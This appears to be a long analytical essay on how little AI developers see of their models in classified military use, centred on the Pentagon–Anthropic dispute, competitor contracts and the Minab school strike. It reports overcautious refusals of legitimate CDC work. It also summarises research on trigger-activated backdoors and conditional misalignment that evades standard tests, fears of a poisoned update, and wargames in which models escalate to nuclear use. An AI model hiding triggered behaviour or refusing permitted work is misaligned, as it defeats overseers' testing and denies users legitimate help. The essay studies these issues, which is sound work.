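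Replacing a model can also take a lot of work. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* describes how staff must disconnect a model from each system separately. That article is about changing suppliers, which took the Pentagon about seven months. Replacing one Claude model with a newer one should be easier, since much of the connecting software could stay.

Testers who check a repair on a closed network can be confident that analysts are using the model they approved, whereas a public service can change overnight without its users knowing. But Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the Pentagon's tests, and only answers feedback and requests. It could spend months training Claude to handle a particular dialect and never find out whether the new version translates real intercepts any better.

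### The fear of a poisoned update

The government's case against Anthropic changed as these facts came out. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model to follow the company's moral views instead of the department's instructions.

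Lin was not persuaded, noting that many suppliers of military software could try to hide something in an update. The Pentagon had announced an audit of the Anthropic technology it already used, and did not claim to have found any tampering. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings people can't inspect. That left only the government's distrust of Anthropic, which Lin found was mostly a reaction to the company's public statements.

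Hidden behaviour is still technically possible. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models that behaved normally until a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Lin observed that the Pentagon tests new models on the kinds of task it intends to give them, and that the government had offered no evidence that this testing would miss a vulnerability. That is a fair ruling on the evidence, but it is less reassuring as a guide to engineering, because testers who don't know the trigger may never try it. The danger is much the same with every supplier, so it justifies examining all of their models closely but is a poor reason to single out Anthropic.

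The D.C. Circuit also considered Anthropic but stressed a different kind of control. In summarising their reasons, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude before delivering it. Anthropic admits that it trains in such restrictions. For example, it has trained Claude not to help make biological or nuclear weapons, and to follow a written set of principles that it calls a constitution. The judges noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from carrying out government users' requests. They added that a recent dispute over a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would do what it needed.

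The majority's reasons don't require Anthropic to have access to the model after installation, so they are compatible with Lin's findings. Anthropic has a great deal of influence over a model while training it and almost none afterwards. The appeals judges' summary concerns training, while Lin was mainly answering a claim about the period after it.

The statute in Lin's case also covers only the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may do so, and mentions anyone who might extract data from a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The 2018 Act's wording could more easily apply to a supplier that openly builds in limits the customer doesn't want. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and argues that Congress's statements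 show it had other threats in mind.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the statute did not authorise the action against Anthropic, so she did not need to decide the free-speech claim, as the law professor Eugene Volokh explained in Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude was still unpredictable and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Those are reasonable worries about any frontier model. One of the few ways to make a model more predictable is to study cases where it behaved unexpectedly, and Anthropic could not see those cases on the Pentagon's systems.

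### What OpenAI, Google and xAI have agreed to

OpenAI says the contract it reached with the Pentagon in February works differently. It says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety filters, runs and updates them itself, and can independently verify that the Pentagon does not use its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It will supply its models only through the cloud, so they will not run on drones or other equipment in the field. It also says it will not provide a version without safety training.

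If this works as described, OpenAI can see considerably more than Anthropic could. OpenAI contrasts its terms with those of other companies, which it says reduced their safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. Later findings about Claude Gov partly support this claim, since its monitor could not block anything and its usage policy had no technical enforcement.

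But secret networks have their own clouds, so OpenAI's staff could not watch the filters from their office computers. Someone inside the secure environment, presumably one of the cleared engineers OpenAI has promised or a cloud provider's employee, would have to read the alarms and install the updates. OpenAI does not explain whether these people may read full conversations, how long the system keeps those conversations, or what these people may tell colleagues without clearances.

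The contract may also be hard to enforce with filters. It allows "all lawful purposes", and its clause on weapons applies only where law or policy requires human control. Software can recognise a request to trace a list of telephone numbers, but it can't determine from the text whether the numbers belong to Americans or whether a court has approved the search. Like Claude Gov's risk scores, filters built to catch forbidden uses would usually miss a bad translation. The cleared safety researchers would be more useful for finding errors, if they had time to read samples of the model's work.

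In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". He wrote it hours after the Pentagon had turned against his company, while a rival was taking over its work, so his opinion is weak evidence of how the filters perform. OpenAI's description isn't strong evidence either, because it dates from the start of the agreement and covers what the company intended to do.

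The White House's memorandum of 5 June may have left OpenAI with less than full discretion, because it bars material changes to a model in use without government approval. An updated filter that starts blocking a type of request might count as a material change. OpenAI's account predates the memorandum and does not settle whether it would.

OpenAI also excluded the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, from this agreement and said that serving them would require a new one. The agreement's terms therefore don't show who can read the records of the GPT-4 installation that Microsoft built for intelligence agencies in 2024.

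Google's terms are known mainly from press reports. The company reportedly agreed to adjust its filters at the government's request and has no veto over how the government uses its models. If so, officials who found a filter too strict could have Google loosen it. Google might learn from such requests which filters got in the way, but it would not learn about wrong answers that the filters let through.

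Even less is public about xAI. Hegseth's January strategy ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so xAI has probably accepted one. The company does not appear to have published anything on who runs Grok's filters on classified networks or whether its staff can see any conversations there.

| Developer | What the terms promise | What is known of practice |
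|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A ban on two uses, with no technical means of enforcing it | No view of prompts or risk scores, and no power to alter or shut down an installed model; undisputed in court |
| OpenAI | Its own filters, run through the cloud, with cleared staff involved | Maven users had tried ChatGPT by September 2026; no public account of what the filters caught or who read the records |
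| Google | Reportedly, filters that it adjusts at the government's request, and no veto | No public account of what Google's staff can see |
| xAI | Probably "any lawful use" | Maven users had tried Grok by September 2026; no public account of filters or records |

Only the first row rests on evidence that an opponent had a chance to challenge. OpenAI, Google or xAI may have much better access than Anthropic did, but nobody outside these companies and the government can confirm it. Even if OpenAI's access turned out to be narrower than it described, the Pentagon had little reason to correct the description in public, since the description made the new agreement look careful.

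The Pentagon also seems to have accepted from OpenAI a degree of control close to what it said it feared from Anthropic. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives in February that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. But a supplier with full discretion over a filter can use it to block requests, which in practice is a small veto. Perhaps the department trusted OpenAI more, or expected to have the final say over the filters whatever OpenAI wrote.

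### Why useful access looks like a threat

The clearest example of the conflict is an Anthropic executive's question to Palantir about the raid in Venezuela. Anthropic could not see for itself how the military had used Claude. In his memo of 2 March, Michael listed such questioning, "during a time of active military operations", among the reasons for treating the company as a risk. The record before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California does not show whether the executive was asking about Claude's ability to do the job, the legality of the use, or something else. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use. The appeals judges nevertheless counted the episode among their reasons for upholding the exclusion.

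Asking a contractor what happened is one of the mildest ways a developer can learn from a deployment it can't see, but suppliers who watched the dispute have good reason to ask less. In a brief to Lin, 38 people who work in the field warned that the government's measures would discourage "professional debate" about the risks of frontier AI. They were mainly concerned with open discussion. Suppliers can give up private questions to a contractor even more easily, because nobody outside will notice.

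The Pentagon also has sensible reasons for caution. A list of prompts from a military headquarters could reveal an operation before it begins. Even a daily count might do so, if questions about one foreign port rose from five to five hundred. A developer's staff include people the government has not vetted, and a hacker who broke into the developer could use any connection that its engineers use. The 2018 Act lists extracting data among the things that make a supplier risky. A security officer would see even a data feed that the Pentagon had approved as another way for secrets to leak, though it would hardly be sabotage.

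The developer's power to change the model raises a stronger objection. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get permission for an exception to one of the two limits. Lin took this as an offer of flexibility, while Michael described it as a demand for an approval role in operations. Anthropic would have learned a lot from such calls about the hardest military uses of Claude. But an officer facing an attack might have had to wait for Anthropic to answer the phone, and few commanders, whatever their politics, would accept that.

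A developer can be allowed to see a model's failures without being able to change the model. A vetted researcher could read records on the agency's premises but not alter the model, and officials would keep the final decision on every new version. The developer could not make an overnight repair like OpenAI's, but it would learn far more than Anthropic did. Anthropic already had the kind of clearance this work requires, a top-secret facility clearance that the Pentagon granted after 18 months of vetting, but it still could not view any prompts.

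On-site reading would not remove the Pentagon's last worry, because the developer would still deliver every repair as a new model. A version that fixes a translation fault could in theory contain a hidden one, and an agency that distrusts its supplier may prefer the errors it already knows. Learning more about the agency's failures helps a supplier repair the model, but it would also help a malicious supplier decide where to hide something. Government officials have to decide how much of that risk to accept, and in this case the official who wrote the risk assessment was also negotiating the contract. Lin found that this broke the department's rules, which assign the assessment to its intelligence office.

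## How far public experience with a model applies to its government version

A developer that can't observe its model on a classified network can still learn from the public version. Training a frontier model from scratch is very expensive, so a government version most likely starts from a public model's weights and gets a little extra training. It should therefore inherit most of the public model's faults, which millions of people have already been finding.

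Public use of a model can reveal faults that its government version shares. This is probably the best reply to the worry about secrecy, and it is largely right. A model that invents court decisions for lawyers will probably invent sources for analysts too. A military copy of the GPT-4o version that flattered people about their business plans would have flattered officers about their battle plans, and the Pentagon could have learned of the problem from news reports. Anthropic also says its Claude Gov models went through the same safety testing as its other models, and the company presumably designed some of those tests around faults the public had found.

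How much public use of a model reveals about faults in its government version depends on whether both versions have those faults, and on whether people outside government ask for the kind of work that brings them out.

### What scale contributes

If a fault appears once in ten million requests, it will appear about a thousand times a week among a public that sends ten billion requests a week, but only about once in ten weeks at an agency whose staff send a million a week. These figures are illustrative, though a million a week roughly fits the tens of millions of prompts that GenAI.mil received in its first five months. When the expected number of appearances is λ, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ), so the agency has an e^(−1), or 37%, chance of going ten weeks without seeing the fault.

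If one person in a hundred recognises the fault and reports it, the developer gets ten public reports a week and can look for what they have in common. The agency would wait 1,000 weeks on average, or about 19 years, for its first report. By then it would have replaced the model many times without learning of a fault that affected its work about five times a year.

All this assumes the fault is equally common in public and official requests. The table adds two invented faults for which that isn't true. It assumes that the rare dialect comes up in one public request in a million and one classified request in twenty.

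| Illustrative fault | Public requests a week that could trigger it | Public appearances a week | Classified requests a week that could trigger it | Classified appearances a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in ten million requests of any kind | 10 billion | 1,000 | 1 million | 0.1 |
| Once in 1,000 translations from a rare dialect | 10,000 | 10 | 50,000 | 50 |
| Once in 1,000 summaries of documents with secrecy markings | None | 0 | 200,000 | 200 |

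The public sends ten thousand times as many requests as the agency, but the agency meets the dialect fault five times as often. This worry is realistic because Anthropic advertises Claude Gov's skill in languages and dialects "critical to national security operations". Public reports would still help with the dialect fault, but they can't help with the last fault, however many people use the public model.

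At least one real problem, Claude's refusals to work with classified material, was close to the last row of the table. It could hardly come up in public use, because few people outside government have such material to give a chatbot.

### Known differences between versions

Besides refusing less, Claude Gov is supposed to be better at interpreting intelligence and defence documents and cybersecurity data. In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't explain how it achieved this or name the public model that each version comes from. An outsider who finds a fault in a public Claude model therefore can't tell how closely an agency's copy is related to that model.

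The two versions are also used for different work. By January 2026, the usage policy for the Pentagon's suppliers had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Although a policy doesn't change a model's weights, it changes what people ask the model to do, and therefore which of its faults they encounter.

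Military staff use ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government on the unclassified GenAI.mil platform. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* calls them custom variants, which could mean that the companies retrained the models or only that they run them with different instructions on separate machines. If the models weren't retrained, nearly everything the public knows about ChatGPT and Grok should apply to them, especially since staff use them mostly for paperwork, much as the public does. Military use adds less to what is known about the consumer versions, because the systems that analyse consumer chats don't receive what military staff type.

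Safety filters also differ between public and government versions. When a filter blocks a request to a public product, nobody outside the company learns what the model would have written. Claude Gov's monitor cannot block anything, and Google's filters are reportedly adjustable, so analysts may be the first people outside the developer to see how a model handles some requests.

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much model behavior the public hasn't seen. It tested 31 public models on 221 questions. US Army veterans wrote the questions to be realistic and common, but also likely to trigger a refusal, so the results overstate how often a soldier would meet one in a normal day. GPT-5.2 refused 95% of the questions and answered 4%. Claude 4.5 Opus refused 45% and answered 39%, and most of its other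 replies avoided the question. DeepSeek R1 answered 67%, the most of any public model tested. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned a blank reply to 13%, probably because of a filter.

FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and benefits if general-purpose ones look unhelpful. Even if their figures are somewhat too high, outsiders would have had about nine answers from which to judge GPT-5.2's accuracy on these questions. A government version that answered the rest would be doing something the public had hardly ever seen the model do.

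### Whether a narrow change stays narrow

Each adjustment may also change behaviour that the developer didn't mean to change, which makes these differences matter more. A 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues suggested this risk. They further trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security hole. The model's answers on unrelated subjects then sometimes included praise for Nazis, dangerous medical advice or a stated wish to take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not produce it, and apparently neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts.

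The best-known figure from that experiment is that about 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned. It comes from eight questions the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

Later work found the same effect with other kinds of bad training data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes training GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and personal finance. Every set of wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned, and subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. This is a problem for anyone who relies on reviewers to clean up training data, since reviewers are most likely to miss the subtle errors.

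Schreiber and Goldstein then ran the largest replication so far, with more than a million responses. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, but when they repeated the training on 12 openly available models, only two showed it consistently. Those two, from DeepSeek and Qwen, were among the largest, with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters. After training on secure code, the DeepSeek model completed the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship", but after training on insecure code, it described hunting the person down with a gun.

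The link with size is worrying because frontier models are large. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits this pattern, as all four large models it covers became less aligned after training on insecure code. But Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that led to misalignment, stopping early would have prevented it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Early stopping did not work for training on reckless medical advice, which made all 12 models score as misaligned, partly because the test questions covered similar topics.

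Some researchers doubt that the effect is as robust as it first seemed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it depends heavily on minor features of the training data. For instance, differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that nobody has settled why such narrow training has such broad effects.

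These experiments all differ from what a developer does when it makes a government version. They used deliberately harmful answers, and there is no sign that Anthropic trained Claude Gov on anything similar. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that if a defence ministry trained a model to refuse less, the model might also deceive its users, but they did not test this. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* treats loss of refusals and emergent misalignment as separate problems.

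There is a little direct evidence on what else changes when a model refuses less. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, compared two small open models with copies altered to stop them refusing. He had each bet on whether Polish shares would rise or fall, a task none refused. Given the same evidence, the altered copies bet on a rise 7 to 12 percentage points more often. FitzGerald and colleagues also found that a small military model became less accurate on other military tasks when they removed most of its refusals.

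These were small models, Fafuła works alone, and a developer with access to the original training can probably reduce refusals more carefully. Still, such modest side effects seem much more likely than a model that turns malicious. They could also last longer, because an officer would report a model that praised Nazis but might well not notice one that had become slightly too optimistic about every plan.

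In the experiment most relevant to classified use, a model's fault did not show up in standard tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were for fish dishes and included a poisonous ingredient, while the rest contained no fish and were harmless. The trained model gave no misaligned answers on the standard tests. It also behaved normally when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

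The effect was stronger with code. After training on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.5% of standard questions, but the rate rose to 22% when the instructions asked for answers formatted as Python code. Further training on as many as 10,000 good examples did not fully remove the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues also revisited training on insecure code requested for teaching, which had seemed harmless in 2025. They found that it left GPT-4.1 misaligned when a prompt mentioned an educational purpose.

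A model trained on intelligence reports could acquire a similar fault if some of those reports contained bad examples. The trigger might be a secrecy marking or the layout of a cable. Public users would never see the fault, because their version would not have had that training, so a clean public record is no evidence against it. Nobody has reported such a case, and the experiments were small and artificial.

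### What simulated nuclear crises show

Outsiders can't test the government versions, but they can give public models military tasks and ask how far the results carry over. They have mostly used wargames. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented countries. All of the models tended to escalate, and in rare cases they turned to violence or nuclear attack. A 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario easily altered their choices.

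In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London used more recent models and much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and chose a public signal and a secret action, which didn't have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

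At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Claude used them in 86% of the games it played, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to that level. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, and no model ever picked one, even when losing badly.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when the game had a deadline. Without one, it was cautious, rarely used nuclear weapons, and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight. A tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have called it the safest of the three models.

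Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, and 21 games is a small number. Each deadline belonged to a particular story, so its effect is hard to separate from the story's. His instructions also gave the leaders personalities, and one was a risk-taker.

A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), had less alarming results. It collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models on 151 nuclear policy scenarios. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers about crises, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models threatened nuclear force more often, in 8% to 22% of answers.

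One Claude model used nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, while the next version never chose them in a different study. Some of the difference comes from how the studies count. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and even a 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would produce it in more than a quarter of games of that length. The rest presumably comes from the set-up, since a long contest against an aggressive rival is very different from a single question, and perhaps from changes between the two Claude versions. A rate from one study is therefore a poor guide to how even a closely related model would behave in another setting.

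The studies agree more on how easily the answers change. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question about a crisis five times, the models gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The average rate of nuclear threats and use was 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear policies. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight became more escalatory when the instructions primed them to use coercion.

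Government versions probably share this sensitivity, since it appears in models from several companies and in quite different tests. An agency could therefore act on the public results, for example by asking a model the same question several times and with different wording before relying on the answer.

The public results can't show how often a government version would recommend something dangerous. Researchers sometimes have to disguise the question to get a public model to answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to say whether to launch a nuclear strike, so the researchers turned the decision into a game in which countries called Alpha and Beta compete for "oranium". All nine models then played. A government version that answers the direct question might treat it more or less seriously than a game.

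Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's caution came from the training in which people rate a model's answers, though he can't prove it from outside OpenAI. If he is right, a government version with some of that training changed might be less cautious in a crisis. Public tests can't settle this, because the public version still has the original training.

A government model also works with the agency's own instructions, documents and software, and Jensen and colleagues say that each such system needs separate testing. In the wargames, models act as national leaders, whereas officials mostly use them to summarise reports or draft options. Counting simulated launches doesn't measure the danger in that work, which is that a model leaves out a peaceful option or makes a threat sound routine, and a human leader then chooses from what remains.

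### Known faults in installed models

Even when both versions have the same fault, a public repair doesn't automatically reach a classified network, where an installed model stays the same until someone replaces it. Government customers have sometimes used old models. In June 2025, Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* noted that they had been able to get Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon. Anthropic had released both in March 2024 and several better models since. Some agencies had moved to Claude Gov that spring, but any office still using the older models had missed more than a year of public repairs.

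Suppose a fault spoils one answer in 10,000, and the developer fixes it in the public version. An agency that sends a million requests a week will get 100 bad answers a week until it installs the new model. If that takes 30 weeks, about as long as ChatGPT took to reach GenAI.mil, the agency will get 3,000 bad answers from a fault that the developer has already repaired. (The fault is invented, and the wait may be too long, since replacing an approved model should be quicker than approving a company's first one.)

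Delay also has advantages. The GPT-4o version that flattered its users was public for only about four days, so an agency that updated its models twice a year would almost certainly have skipped it. A model that has been public for a year has a much longer list of known faults than one released last month. Meeting the Pentagon's 30-day target would bring repairs sooner but lose most of that advantage.

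Known faults do less harm if the people using the model have heard of them. Someone therefore has to keep track of which public model each installed copy is related to, collect the faults people report in the public model, and test whether the agency's copy has them too. Testing for an obvious fault could take an afternoon. But an analyst who uses a model through another company's software may not know its version, and agencies don't appear to publish which versions run on their classified networks.

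Developers also retire old public models. If an agency keeps using its version of a retired model, outside researchers may lose access to the public model most similar to it. They can test newer public models, but those may no longer have the faults that matter to the agency.

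## Which failures in government use have become known, and how

The clearest public example of a government customer getting a fault fixed comes from a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 2025 the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Court papers mention the refusals but don't quote the prompts. The model probably treated some legitimate public-health questions as suspicious, because the CDC studies dangerous diseases and Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological weapons.

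Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government and outside partners to make Claude usable for the agency's work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. During that winter's contract talks with the Pentagon, Anthropic was still describing the issue as "almost resolved". Judge Lin found nothing to suggest that the CDC was unhappy with the outcome.

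Refusals are about the easiest fault to correct, because users notice them at once and, at a civilian agency, can usually show the developer the prompt. No outsider seems to have checked the fix at the CDC, but staff there would soon have noticed if the refusals had continued.

The public heard about the refusals because the government repeatedly cited them in its court briefs against Anthropic as a reason for distrust. Without the lawsuit, the refusals, a mostly solved problem at a health agency, would probably have stayed private. There may be many similar corrections that nobody had a reason to publicise.

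### What "only positive feedback" can mean

The Anthropic executive who described the CDC refusals in a sworn declaration also said in the same declaration that government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance. The executive presumably considered refusals a matter of policy rather than performance.

The Pentagon's side of the case is more informative. The Pentagon had used Claude for more than a year and could have asked any of its offices for examples of bad work. Yet the incidents its lawyers relied on were the CDC refusals and one executive's question about a military operation. Because the Pentagon needed reasons to distrust Anthropic, it would have had a strong motive to mention any serious failure that officials recognised as Claude's fault. That they cited none is some evidence that officials knew of no such failure by early March 2026.

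The Pentagon's whole written case was a four-page memo about sabotage. Its omission of ordinary mistakes isn't strong evidence that officials knew of none, because such mistakes would have added little to the case. Details of a failure in a secret operation might also have been too sensitive to file. The military was relying on Claude in Iran when Emil Michael wrote the memo, so complaining about the model's accuracy would have been awkward. The memo also provides no evidence about errors that no official recognised.

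### Claude in the Venezuela raid

American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, and press reports later said they had used Claude. Claude's role in the operation is not public. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives Maduro as an example of the unknown or moving targets that military AI is mostly meant to find, but doesn't separate Claude's work from that of other software. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among Claude's national security uses. Any of these could have helped plan a raid.

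None of these accounts describes an error by Claude in Venezuela. Its use there attracted attention because it became part of a dispute between a supplier and a customer. Even Lin's order refers only to an "Operation Incident" and doesn't name the operation.

The dispute has also distorted some accounts of what happened. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that Anthropic's executives learned after an operation how the military had used Claude, and then demanded limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. But according to the undisputed facts in Lin's order, those limits had always been in the military's usage policy, and in autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop them. The operation therefore didn't start the dispute, though it may have made it worse.

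### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Counts of the dead, most of them children, range from 157 (a United Nations mission) to 182 (Iranian state media). Claude was still part of Maven, the military's intelligence system, because the administration had ordered agencies to stop using Claude only the day before.

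Officials who described the first findings to The New York Times (2026) blamed old data. The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed new public entrances and a painted sports field. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, still labelled the building as military, and officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used the agency's data to set the coordinates.

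Reuters (2026) also cited two sources who pointed to outdated targeting data. A Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) likewise attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. These reports all appeared on the same day, so they may share some sources.

The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike and wrote a note about them. The people choosing targets missed the note because the systems involved were not connected. The correction therefore stalled at the second step, getting the observation to someone who could act on it.

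The military's databases also contained more general warnings that information about possible Iranian targets was badly out of date, but senior commanders bypassed them, according to the CNN reporter Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of his sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that there had been repeated warnings to verify the information again.

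If these sources are right, the software flagged the problem and people overrode it. Other checks could also have caught the mistake. When DIA data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against newer satellite images. Human reviewers normally recheck each planned target in the last day or two before a strike.

### Whether a model had a part in the strike

It is unknown whether Claude or any other AI model contributed to the mistake. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause, but Just Security reported later that month that the inquiry was still examining human error, an AI-assisted system, and a combination of the two as possible causes.

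Albergotti's sources were more certain, and they blamed people. They said the naval base would have been on a list of fixed targets that the United States had built up over decades, with military lawyers reviewing it. He concluded that the early suspicion of AI was wrong. That conclusion seems premature, because the investigation was unfinished and several of his sources described how targeting normally works, not what happened in this case.

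The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 23 October, and AI's role remained unresolved, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The article also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Even if it did, Maven may only have passed on what the databases contained, and the recommendation would not show what Claude did inside Maven. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but a person who approves a target can still be relying on a faulty recommendation.

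Descriptions of Claude's role in Maven also vary. The New York Times writes that Claude does not directly create targets but works with other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti describes it as quickly scanning and summarising documents. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials as saying that Maven as a whole identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. Some of these differences may arise because reporters credit Claude with work done by other parts of Maven.

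Understanding the mistake requires knowing what Claude did. If Claude summarised the file on the naval base and the file contained only the outdated label, an accurate summary would have repeated the label, and the fault would lie in the database. If the file also contained a warning about its age and Claude's summary left it out, Claude would have made a serious error that a reader could easily miss. Records of Claude's prompts and answers could show what happened, if the military kept them. Anthropic can't see the prompts, and the Pentagon has not released any.

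AI could also have contributed without making an error. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify existing intelligence failures by changing the conditions in which officers and lawyers make judgments. The reported haste fits this argument, since a system that produces targets faster leaves less time to check each one. But the argument is hard to test, and the United States has made a similar mistake without AI tools. In 1999 it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA, using outdated maps, had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency.

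More use of AI might have prevented the Minab strike. Air Force Times noted that the school had its own website, and it also appeared in Iranian business listings. A model instructed to search public sources for every building on the target list could well have found it. The models the military was using may still have been at fault, but the case isn't simply evidence against military AI.

### What the military changed after Minab

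By September, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven in response to the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which relays another Bloomberg report. Maven can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Analysts also get more information from public sources, and the military has tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

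These repairs are sensible, but they only partly address two of the reported causes. Maven still can't correct the military's main intelligence databases, so an old label stays there until someone changes it. Commanders also reportedly bypassed the warnings they already had, so more warnings will help only if commanders heed them.

The lessons seem to have spread slowly inside the military. DIA analysts almost always review all the relevant imagery and intelligence after a notable strike, but Cohen reports that this review had not begun by early July. Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviewing the people involved, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used that information to avoid similar mistakes.

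There are two explanations for the missing review. A US official told CNN that an independent inquiry had replaced it, because the initial review had made clear that people outside Central Command needed to investigate the strike thoroughly. Cohen's sources blamed fear of embarrassment. The year before, a DIA review of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had contradicted President Trump's claim that they were "obliterated", and the agency's director later lost his job. Both explanations may be partly true. An independent inquiry is a good idea, but holding one didn't require keeping the interviews from nearly everyone else.

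The Pentagon also had fewer people working to prevent such a mistake. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that before the strike, Hegseth had drastically scaled back an office Congress created to stop the military from accidentally targeting civilians.

### Losing Claude, and complaints about GenAI.mil

Offices that moved from Claude to other models could have produced useful evidence about errors by running both on the same work. Most of what the public has heard is Michael's assurance, reported by Vincent, that the change had "been great". He said what users liked and which model was fastest, but gave no error rates.

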